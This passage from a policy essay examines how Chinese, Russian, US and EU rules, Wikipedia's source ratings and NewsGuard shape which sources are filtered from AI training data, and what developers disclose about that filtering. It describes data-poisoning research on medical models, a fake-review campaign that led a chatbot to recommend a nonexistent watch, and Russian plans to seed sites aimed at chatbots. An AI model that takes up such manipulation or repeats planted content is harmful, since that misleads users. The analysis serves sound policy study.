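The Chinese rule is in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for public generative AI services better known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory (hence the "T"), but it supports the official registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it. The organisations that drafted it include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and many of the companies it applies to, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation in 2026, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete.

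Before collecting data from a source, a developer must assess a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer tests each source again and applies the same limit. The May 2024 draft, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), had the same limit but did not define a source. The final text defines it as a web domain, a data provider, an open training dataset or something similar. The limit therefore applies to each source separately, not to the corpus as a whole.

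How a developer defines a source can affect how much text is removed. If the schoolteacher's site has twelve essays and a checker objects only to the one about the famine, about 8% of the site is objectionable and the developer loses all twelve essays. If she had posted them on a blogging platform with millions of other posts, the platform would probably pass. The developer would still have to remove the famine essay, because another clause requires developers to filter all training data, but could keep the other eleven.

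A limit on whole sources also magnifies a detector's mistakes. The hypothetical propaganda detector in the earlier example flagged 20% of a sincere minority's pages and about 1% of everyone else's. Under a 5% limit, a site that published only the minority's pages would be removed entirely, including the 80% of pages the detector didn't flag, while an ordinary site would pass.

The standard lists 31 risks, of which 29 count towards the limit. Some are familiar from Western policies, such as discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The political ones come under the heading of content that violates "socialist core values":

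- inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, and harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.

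Only one of these eight mentions falsehood. A true account of a famine can harm the national image as much as a false one, and probably more. The two risks that don't count towards the limit concern inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine, so a site full of honest mistakes about chemistry could pass.

An appendix describes how assessors can check the filtered data. They read at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run software over at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must pass. The developer must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks above, and update it at least once a week.

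A model still has to answer questions about Chinese history. The assessors also need a set of questions that a model should not refuse, with at least 20 each on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of the listed risks, as judged by the assessors.

The standard requires developers who use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but gives no ratio. According to the translator, "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The Chinese-language sources most likely to contradict the mainland's official history therefore count as foreign.

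Developers make the individual judgements themselves and keep records, and an assessor reviews at least 10% of them. The standard requires one channel for complaints about intellectual property and another for complaints from users and the public. But developers don't have to tell a website that it has failed the 5% test, so the schoolteacher would probably never know she had something to complain about.

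### A number from medicine

On 5 August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security published a warning on its WeChat account about contaminated training data. The ministry counted false information, fabricated narratives and "biased viewpoints" as pollution, according to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), a report in the state newspaper *China Daily*. The ministry also cited research showing that harmful outputs can increase by 11.2% when as little as 0.01% of the training text is false.

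Zou does not name the research, and neither does Lan (2025), who repeats the figure in *AI*, a column in the state magazine *Beijing Review*. The figure probably comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Daniel Alber and colleagues. Alber's team replaced a small part of a public corpus with AI-written medical misinformation, trained new models on the result, and had clinicians judge whether the models' output was harmful.

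If that is the source, it doesn't support the ministry's political use of the figure. The researchers knew the planted text was false because medicine has trials and established findings to compare it with, and the clinicians could recognise dangerous advice. The team's defence was to check models' output against a database of known medical relationships, and nobody has such a database for the death toll of a disputed famine. The experiment also didn't test "biased viewpoints", which may contain no false statements.

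The 11.2% increase is also hard to interpret because neither article explains whether it is relative or in percentage points. If 10% of a model's answers were harmful to begin with, the share would rise to 11.1% in the first case and 21.2% in the second.

The warning also fits badly with the national standard. A corpus in which 4% of the items are objectionable can pass the manual check, and 4% is 400 times the share that alarmed the ministry. If attackers had planted 0.01% of the items, a random sample of 4,000 would contain none of them about two times in three. The standard's sampling can keep an unwelcome opinion rare, but it would usually miss an attack of the size the ministry describes. (For backdoors, the standard has a separate clause, which tells developers to inspect their models regularly.)

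Lan goes further than the ministry's warning by counting a failure to identify and delete harmful information as data poisoning. Unlike NIST's, Lan's definition doesn't require an adversary, so a developer could be guilty of poisoning a corpus just by leaving the schoolteacher's essay in it, if her government considers the essay harmful.

Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, warned in *China Daily* of adversaries who inject content contrary to core socialist values. As a political example of poisoning, he pointed to foreign models that had generated separatist text about Xizang, the Chinese government's name for Tibet. But people have openly argued for Tibetan independence for decades, in books and newspapers that crawlers collect, so a model could repeat those arguments without anyone having attacked it. Zhang wants malicious poisoning to be a crime, which would make it dangerous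 to infer an attack from such text. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, was more cautious in the same article, saying that attempts to manipulate AI are usually isolated acts rather than coordinated conspiracies.

### From fake watches to hostile forces

In March 2026, the China Media Project, a research group that studies the language of Chinese official media, described how "AI poisoning" had acquired a political meaning. State television was using the phrase for consumer fraud. For its annual Consumer Rights Day programme, an industry insider invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with "black hole-level battery life". He or she then spread fake reviews of it using software bought from a Chinese shopping site. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the watch. As with the hot-dog championship, the chatbot must have retrieved the reviews.

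Four days before the programme, Miao Wei, a senior member of China's national advisory body, had written about AI risks in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. He mentioned "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase closely associated with warnings about hostile Western forces. In November 2025, a journal under the same newspaper warned about data poisoning and "attacks by hostile forces" on AI used in government. In December, the Ministry of State Security complained of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives".

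David Bandurski, the project's director, argues that real harm to consumers helps legitimise restrictions that go too far. He also describes Miao's article as part of a coordinated campaign, which the timing suggests but doesn't prove. The quotations support his main point well enough, since a regulator can stop people from advertising watches that don't exist without mentioning hostile forces.

The ministry has a fair point about Western perspectives. Zhang puts the Chinese share of global training data at only 1.3%, so much of what models learn about China presumably comes from foreigners. But the *Nature* study found that commercial models give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when people ask in Chinese. The ministry and the *Nature* researchers worry about many of the same models, but each blames the sources the other prefers.

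### Russia and Wikipedia

In Russia, the main target is Wikipedia. On 19 November 2026, the Prosecutor General's Office warned the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, that it could declare the foundation an "undesirable" organisation. Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026) quotes the prosecutors as alleging a "targeted information campaign to destabilise the situation" in the country. The prosecutors did not specify what they considered destabilising, according to Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026), and the passages Mediazona quotes do not mention AI.

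The Russian press made the connection with AI over the following week. On 21 November, RT's Russian-language site quoted Anton Nemkin, a member of parliament, as saying that any large site shaping millions of people's ideas about history and politics becomes an instrument of influence. The news site Lenta.ru noted that Nemkin is deputy chair of the parliamentary committee on digital development and AI. On 27 November, the news site FederalPress ran an article titled, in translation, "Fake factory: how Wikipedia rewrites the history of Russia and poisons AI". It accused Wikipedia of distorting the Second World War and of hosting entire invented eras in its foreign-language editions, and reported calls for "sovereign" sources of knowledge.

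The charge about invented eras probably refers to a real hoax on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, where one editor spent years making up episodes of medieval Russian history in more than 200 articles before a reader exposed them in 2022. A model trained on an earlier snapshot could have learned them as fact. The hoax was a serious failure, but it had nothing to do with the articles that Russian officials most want removed. Meduza reports that since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia has repeatedly fined the Wikimedia Foundation for refusing to take down articles about the war.

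So far this is a complaint, and Russia has not ordered developers to remove Wikipedia from their training data. But designating the Wikimedia Foundation "undesirable" could have much the same effect inside the country. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026), the authorities would block the foundation's websites and could prosecute people who share links to its material or screenshots of it. Donors could face up to five years in prison. Reading would remain legal, and training a model is arguably a kind of reading, but a Russian company whose chatbot quotes Wikipedia and links to it would be taking an obvious risk.

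Such a company could use Ruwiki as a substitute. Launched in 2023, Ruwiki is a censored copy of the Russian Wikipedia and the most heavily promoted of several government-funded attempts to replace it. Mediazona says these attempts have largely failed. That matters less for training, because a developer can include an encyclopedia in a corpus even if hardly anyone reads it.

Other Russians seem to have had the same idea. Bloomberg journalists obtained 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe plans in the files for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and phony think tanks, intended to influence people and chatbots. The files are evidence of plans, not of any effect on a model.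 The planned reference sites were meant to be instruments of influence, which is what Nemkin says Wikipedia has become.

### The American rule on neutrality

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It covers language models that federal agencies buy. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The order is therefore aimed at developers who alter depictions of history for political reasons, rather than at outsiders who plant text in training data.

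On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order's two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts, to prioritise historical accuracy, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

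Every vendor must hand over four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask how pretraining and post-training affected factual accuracy, what the filters block, and how the model did on tests of political bias. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with any other government's rules. A vendor whose model had gone through China's 5% test would presumably have to disclose that. Vought advises agencies against demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters. If a model breaks the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can terminate the contract.

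Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires two years after its date unless the budget office decides otherwise.

The memorandum doesn't list sources to remove, and whether a developer violates its second principle depends on intent. Suppose one company secretly drops a group of conservative blogs because its managers dislike their politics, while another company's quality classifier drops the same blogs because they are badly written. The two corpora are identical, but only the first company has clearly broken the rule. A third company that drops the blogs for political reasons and tells its users may also comply, because the rule rewards disclosure by allowing judgements that users can readily see. A drawback of focusing on intent is that a company that never measures the political tilt of its filters can more easily say it didn't intend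 any.

The first principle fits the schoolteacher's case fairly well, because a truthful model should present the death toll as uncertain. But the agency would first have to accept her registers as reliable information, and Vought does not define "reliable".

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the principles into contract terms. The department sent the letter to its contracting officers on 8 May, about two months after the deadline. Bidders must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, and describe where their data came from and how they manage it. A new contract clause makes compliance a condition of eligibility and payment. The department also wants independent tests, such as asking a model pairs of questions that differ only in their political side.

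The letter doesn't specify how detailed the description of data must be, so a vendor might satisfy the requirement with a sentence about "publicly available web data" or might list every filter. The letter also exempts management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy too complex to apply to research for now. Ordinary office software that includes some AI may be exempt as well.

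### What EU sanctions cover

The EU instead bans named outlets. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the Union. It has since added many others. The ban, in Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014, covers anyone who broadcasts the outlets' content or helps to do so, including internet providers and video-sharing platforms.

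That wording covers distribution but does not mention collecting text or training a model, and a developer who copies RT's articles into a corpus is not broadcasting them. A chatbot that shows a user long passages from RT is a harder case, because a court could decide that its operator was helping to distribute them. The EU also requires developers to disclose a summary of their training data, but this requirement doesn't ban any source.

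The ban has not kept RT out of training data. The RT article that Llama 3.1 could recite was published in January 2023, ten months after the ban began. Common Crawl and Meta are American organisations, and the ban probably never applied to what they collected outside the EU.

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers had found chatbots still citing an outlet banned by the EU. This is mainly a retrieval problem, and the EU could address it fairly easily by clarifying that the ban covers search tools inside chatbots. Extending the ban to training would do less, because it would run into the same problems as deleting Chinese state media.

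### Who decides, and who can object?

| Government | Who decides | How precise the standard is | Who can contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Developers, whom assessors check | Exact percentages, but very broad categories | The standard gives excluded sites no procedure |
| Russia | Prosecutors, for the threatened ban | No published test of what poisons AI | The foundation, which received no evidence to answer |
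| United States | Each agency that buys a model | Two broad principles about outputs and intent | The vendor, which can correct the model or dispute the contract |
| European Union | The Council | A list of named outlets, which does not mention training | Listed outlets, in the EU's courts |

Applying China's standard takes subjective judgment, despite its many numbers. Its percentages only count pages that somebody has already judged to harm the national image or undermine social stability, and two honest checkers could disagree about most of a history website. The EU's list is much easier to apply because anyone can see whether an outlet is on it. The Council also has to give reasons for putting an outlet there. RT France knew about its ban and was able to challenge it in the EU's General Court, which heard its arguments and ruled against it in July 2022.

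A list also doesn't show whether a particular article is true. If RT reprinted the schoolteacher's essay, an EU broadcaster could not carry RT's version, but her own site would be unaffected. Under China's standard, the essay could fail wherever it appeared, even if her death toll were correct, because true statements can also harm the national image.

None of the four gives an individual author a clear way to challenge the removal of one text from a corpus. The American rule comes closest to addressing the author's interest, since users can report an answer that omits a credible dispute, but the complaint goes to the agency or the vendor, and neither has to restore the text.

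A developer who sells one model in several countries may be tempted to remove whatever any government objects to. For the war in Ukraine, that could mean removing both RT and Wikipedia, and training only on sources that no government has objected to yet.

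## How do encyclopedias and rating firms shape the choice?

Developers also inherit judgements about sources from people who work for neither a government nor an AI company. The most influential are probably the volunteers who edit Wikipedia, because most developers include its articles in their corpora. For its first Llama model, in 2023, Meta also used Wikipedia's references to filter other web pages. It trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random ones, and dropped pages that didn't resemble the cited ones. If editors agree to stop citing a newspaper, they change what the articles say and may also change which other pages a filter like Meta's keeps.

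Wikipedia's effect on filters is probably weak, because the filters respond mostly to style and some developers have stopped using Wikipedia as their example of good text. But models still train on Wikipedia articles.

### How editors rate a source

English Wikipedia has a public list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, of sources that editors have repeatedly argued about. According to the list, a source usually needs two significant discussions to be included, or one "request for comment", a formal debate open to other editors. The examples in the table date from May 2024.

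| Rating | What it means for an editor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Usually fine to cite in its area of expertise | Agence France-Presse |
| No consensus | Depends on the context | Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency, on general topics |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, and never cite about a living person | Anadolu Agency, on international politics |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial facts about the source itself | ANNA News, a pro-Kremlin agency |
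| Blacklisted | The software blocks links, usually because of spam | City-Data, a content farm |

A request for comment ends with a written closing statement, which only a newer request can overturn. Any editor can start a new request by bringing new evidence or a new argument, but repeatedly reopening a recent, clear decision may count as disruption.

Editors sometimes correct their own mistakes. In 2019 they deprecated a batch of sites associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, and the Ukrainian outlet 112 Ukraine ended up on the blacklist. The next year somebody pointed out that the 2019 debate had never explicitly covered it. Editors reversed the blacklisting but still judged the outlet generally unreliable.

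The schoolteacher's site is not on the list, but its absence is not evidence of its quality either way. Editors generally consider self-published work unreliable unless its author is an established expert, and according to the list, a claim with no better source may be inaccurate. This rule is sensible for volunteers who can't check parish registers themselves, but it also means the article on the famine will give the official death toll until somebody publishes a different one in a journal or book. Until then, every model that trains on the article will learn the official figure.

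Each language edition sets its own standards. The Persian Wikipedia, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media, much of which English-language editors reject.

### One decision from start to finish

Until 2024, English Wikipedia rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) as generally reliable, including on American hate groups, based on a 2020 debate. The rating came with a note that some editors considered the ADL biased on Israel and Palestine. In April 2024 editors reopened the question, and about 120 of them argued over it for two months. Their views ranged from full support to considering the ADL "categorically unreliable".

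The closing statements that June divided the question into three parts:

- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the ADL became generally unreliable.
- On antisemitism, it remained roughly reliable where Israel and Zionism were not involved.
- Its database of hate symbols was reliable on whether a symbol exists, but not on details such as the symbol's history.

An administrator who assessed the debate wrote that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it, and that it habitually conflated criticism of the Israeli government with antisemitism. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in such decisions.

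An objector can read the whole argument and see which findings to rebut, and few developers offer anything comparable for their filters. But most editors use pseudonyms, so outsiders can't tell who the 120 editors were or how well they represented anyone else. The person who closes a debate is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes. This makes it harder for an organised group to win by numbers, but it gives the closer a good deal of power.

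A developer who turned the list into a blocklist would lose the three-part distinction and have to keep or drop the ADL's whole site.

### Does the list lean left?

The Media Research Center, a conservative American group, compared the list with political ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies news outlets as left, centre or right. According to AllSides' summary of the February 2025 results, Wikipedia's editors had rated 22 of 29 right-leaning outlets generally unreliable or worse and none generally reliable, while rating 84% of left-leaning outlets generally reliable. The group's *Wikipedia effectively blacklists ALL Right-Leaning Media, Including Newsmax* calls this an institutionalised blacklist.

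The number of right-leaning outlets with a good rating depends on which outlets are classed as right-leaning. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, another critical article, found two American conservative outlets with a good rating, *The Wall Street Journal* and the defunct *Weekly Standard*. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025), a reply to the Media Research Center, adds *Reason*, *The Economist* and *The Telegraph*, among others.

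The reply concedes that the charge "isn't entirely baseless" but argues that editors had good reasons. Breitbart, for example, linked the politician Chuck Hagel to a nonexistent group called "Friends of Hamas", and Newsmax settled a lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 election. These failures are serious, but a list of one side's worst errors can't show that editors judge both sides by the same standard. Showing that would require comparing error rates and corrections across outlets on both sides.

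*Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) comes closer, using nearly 30 million citations from English Wikipedia, about a tenth of which had both a political score and a reliability score. It found a moderate but significant liberal lean in the choice of news sources. If editors favored left-leaning outlets only because those outlets are more accurate, reliability should correlate with political leaning, but PsyPost reports that the researchers found no simple link between them. This weakens The Wikipedian's explanation, though the reliability scores are fairly crude. They come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which may review as few as ten headlines and five stories per outlet.

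Other evidence suggests that even an impartial list would exclude more right-leaning outlets than left-leaning ones. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) examined news links on Twitter in six Western countries and found that the right shared sites with lower reliability scores than the left did in all six. But the scores came from NewsGuard, and people who think Wikipedia's list is biased often think the same of NewsGuard.

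The list would matter much more if a developer used it as a filter. Suppose a developer drops every outlet that editors rate generally unreliable or worse. On the Media Research Center's figures, at least 84% of left-leaning outlets would stay, but only 7 of the 29 right-leaning ones, or 24%. If every outlet supplied the same amount of text, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning news would rise by a factor of at least

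0.84 ÷ 0.24 = 3.5

After this filter, a balanced collection of news would lean further left than any of the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured. The filter could also keep Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* lists under "no consensus". Editors designed the ratings to help people decide which sources to cite for facts, which is a different task from choosing training text.

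### Pressure on Wikipedia

Anyone who wants to influence models has a reason to influence Wikipedia, and Russia's threat to ban the site's parent foundation is only one form of pressure.

In June 2026, Polish media reported that Russian propaganda was filling Wikimedia Commons, the library of more than 140 million free images, recordings and videos that supplies Wikipedia. *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (Spider's Web, 2026) gives the annexation of Crimea as the main example. According to Marcin Żabiński, who advises Poland's foreign minister on disinformation, a search for material on Crimea returns mostly Russian sources, including pictures of rallies in favour of annexation and of officials signing documents. The pictures may be genuine but still mislead, because pictures of Ukrainian losses and protests are harder to find.

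Żabiński considers this a deliberate attempt to influence AI. The Polish Wikimedia association disagrees. In Geekweek Interia's *Rosjanie zalewają propagandą Wikimedię. Tak manipulują wiedzą AI*, it attributes the imbalance to Commons accepting only freely licensed files, and says nobody has documented coordinated interference. The association's explanation seems likelier on this evidence, although a government could also choose free licences for strategic reasons. Either way, adding Ukrainian pictures would help more than deleting Russian ones. Neither report measured an effect on a model.

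American officials have also accused Wikipedia of tolerating manipulation. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the federal prosecutor for Washington, accused the Wikimedia Foundation in a letter of letting foreign actors spread propaganda and rewrite historical events. He did not name the actors or give examples, according to a report quoted by AllSides.

In August, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, and his colleague Nancy Mace asked the foundation for records on organised attempts to bias articles, including articles about Israel. They also requested names, IP addresses and other identifying details of editors whom Wikipedia's arbitrators had disciplined. In October, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the foundation about left-wing bias and its source ratings. It is reasonable to investigate coordinated editing, since a small group can distort an obscure article for years. But editors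 on disputed subjects often depend on anonymity, and demanding their names may drive away honest editors too.

Elon Musk built a rival instead, Grokipedia, which has no volunteers to argue over sources. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok accepts or rejects them. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis at Cornell Tech, who found that Grokipedia's articles contained 100 citations of LifeSiteNews, which opposes vaccines, 42 of Stormfront, a forum for white nationalists, and 34 of InfoWars, which spreads conspiracy theories.

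Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that 2.6 million of Grokipedia's citations, or 6%, went to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate poorly, which implies about 43 million citations in total. The three notorious sites together account for only about four in every million. The 6% figure is more informative, but it relies on Wikipedia's standard, which Musk and his allies reject. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, wants Wikipedia to abolish "source blacklists". Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source.

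### NewsGuard and its critics

NewsGuard, which ran the chatbot audit of Pravda stories, employs journalists to rate news sites. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) lists the nine criteria NewsGuard used that year. Five concern how a site handles information: whether it repeatedly publishes false content, presents information responsibly, corrects errors, separates news from opinion and avoids deceptive headlines. The other four concern whether the site discloses its ownership and financing, its advertising, who is in charge, and who creates the content.

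None of the criteria refers to politics, but an exile newspaper that hides its owners, editors and writers from the police would fail three of them even if it printed nothing false. A state news agency that names its editor and declares its owner would pass those three.

Conservative critics make a different complaint. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Advertisers use the ratings to avoid unreliable sites, so a low score can cost an outlet money. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. Neither the complaints from both sides nor the low average scores for right-leaning outlets prove whether the ratings are biased.

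The dispute has been in court since early 2026. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* gives the sequence:

- In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and journalistic work, going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages.
- The FTC also approved a merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.
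- On 6 February 2026 NewsGuard sued, calling the demand and the condition unconstitutional retaliation for its journalism.
- In April the FTC reached a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They may no longer steer advertising by views on the truthfulness or journalistic standards of news outlets, unless an advertiser explicitly asks.
- The FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying that the settlement had resolved the matter.

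Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued on 6 October that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The appeal judges also asked what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

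The settlements bind advertising agencies, so an AI developer can still buy the ratings. But a developer that sells to the US government might hesitate, because federal purchasing rules forbid intentional partisan judgements in a model's outputs and the FTC's chair regards NewsGuard as partisan.

### Ratings in training and in retrieval

NewsGuard sells its ratings and a catalogue of false claims to AI companies for use in training models and screening the models' answers. The clearest known example is Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot quoted NewsGuard's ratings in some answers in early 2023. The chatbot retrieved those ratings while answering, which doesn't show that Microsoft or its partner OpenAI used them to filter training data.

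The Olmo 3, FineWeb, RefinedWeb and DCLM papers describe their filters in detail, and none of them lists NewsGuard's ratings or Wikipedia's source list. The descriptions that Anthropic and OpenAI published for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are too brief to rule out such ratings.

If a developer did filter by ratings, how it treated unrated sites would probably matter more than the scores. Raters cover a small fraction of the web, mostly news. A rule that drops low-scoring sites would keep the schoolteacher's essay, but a rule that keeps only high-scoring sites would remove it along with nearly every other personal website.

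## What is disclosed about filtering, and how could a removal be challenged?

An author can challenge a removal only after learning of it. Two laws, one in the European Union and one in California, now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Both mainly serve people who fear that a model has used their work, so developers must describe the data they trained on in much more detail than the data they filtered out.

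### What the two laws ask for

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the Union to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

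The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form on which developers list the top 10% of domain names their own crawlers collected from, ranked by how much content came from each. For a large public dataset such as Common Crawl, they give a name and a link, and describe in general terms how they chose any part they used. A developer that crawled a million sites would list the 100,000 that supplied the most content. The schoolteacher's small site would be missing from that list whether the developer had used her essay or discarded it.

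The form's only question about removal concerns illegal content, such as terrorist material, and its instructions explicitly exclude "data selection practices". The Commission wanted to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential. A developer can therefore comply fully without mentioning a rule about propaganda.

The Commission makes one recommendation that might help the schoolteacher. It encourages developers to answer people with a legitimate interest who ask whether training included protected work from an unlisted site. The Commission had copyright holders in mind, and she holds the copyright in her essay. If the developer said no, she would know that her essay was not in the training data. But the developer would not have to answer, or to explain why the essay was left out.

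California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including whether the developer cleaned or modified them and for what purpose. This comes closer to asking about filters than the EU form does, but "to remove low-quality text" would probably be a sufficient answer. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. (US federal agencies can ask for more, but only about models they buy.)

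### What the published summaries reveal

Developers were slow to comply with the EU rule. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five documents that resembled a summary (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. One was a file in which Microsoft answered a question about its data sources by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

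Many more summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list that grew out of the same research, includes 80 summaries and names 46 models that seem to lack one. It also cites press reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

The summaries from two leading companies tell readers little about what was excluded. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills the box for domain names with categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It states several times that OpenAI filtered the data for quality and safety, but defines neither. The only list of sites it mentions is the US Trade Representative's list of markets notorious for piracy, which OpenAI uses "as a signal" when deciding what to exclude. That list is public, so a reader who finds a pirate site on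 it can infer that OpenAI probably dropped the site, and why, but the reader cannot do this for a Pravda site or the schoolteacher's.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, is no more specific. In the domain box, Anthropic mentions technical documentation, open-source software and maths sites, and says some addresses end in ".com, .org, and .net". It describes its removal of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither company mentions news sites among its main domain types, so readers can't tell how much journalism either company's crawler collected.

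The AI Accountability Lab gave both summaries a D+ for usefulness. In August, the Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most named Common Crawl without saying which version they used. An author needs to know the version to check whether her page was in the archive.

A better grade for the developer would not necessarily help a site owner whose site was excluded. The Swiss AI Initiative earned an A and an A+ for its Apertus models, but the Lab grades how well a developer fills in the form, and the form has no question about which sites the developer excluded. The site owner also has no obvious place to complain. OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* offers a form for complaints about the company's compliance with copyright commitments, but no way to request that a site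 be put back in.

### Where companies stand on data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of companies, scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale. The average fell to about 41, from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect stricter questions and a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other large developers averaged 36. Training data remains one of the subjects on which developers disclose least.

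Three of the index's indicators concern data processing, including its methods and purpose. A company could probably satisfy them by describing its filters without naming any site they removed. Disclosure also varies with the audience. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, yet the AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for four of IBM's recent Granite models.

Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models, including data. This may be because business customers ask more questions. If so, a large customer that asked for a log of excluded sites might get one sooner than a regulator would.

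### What anyone can check in an open corpus

Dolma 3 (the main Olmo 3 corpus), DCLM and FineWeb are public, and so are the tools that selected their text. The schoolteacher, or a friend who can program, could look up her page's address in Common Crawl's index and then search the finished corpus for it. If her page is in the archive but not in the corpus, they could run the published filters on it one by one. They might find that the language detector gave it a 40% chance of being English, below the 65% cut-off.

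This takes some effort, since the Dolma 3 training mixture is about four terabytes, and may not give an answer. Testing deduplication would require the other pages that the developers compared with hers, and a page that passed every filter may still be missing because the final sampling didn't pick it. But she would learn far more than she could from any of the commercial summaries.

Open data also lets people see when one exclusion affects several models. When Ceron and colleagues looked for models with separate training data, they found that Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a model from Hugging Face, shared seven datasets, so an exclusion from any of those datasets affects both models. She can find the rule that removed her essay, but she has no right of appeal, and the developers have no duty to reconsider it.

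### The case for secrecy

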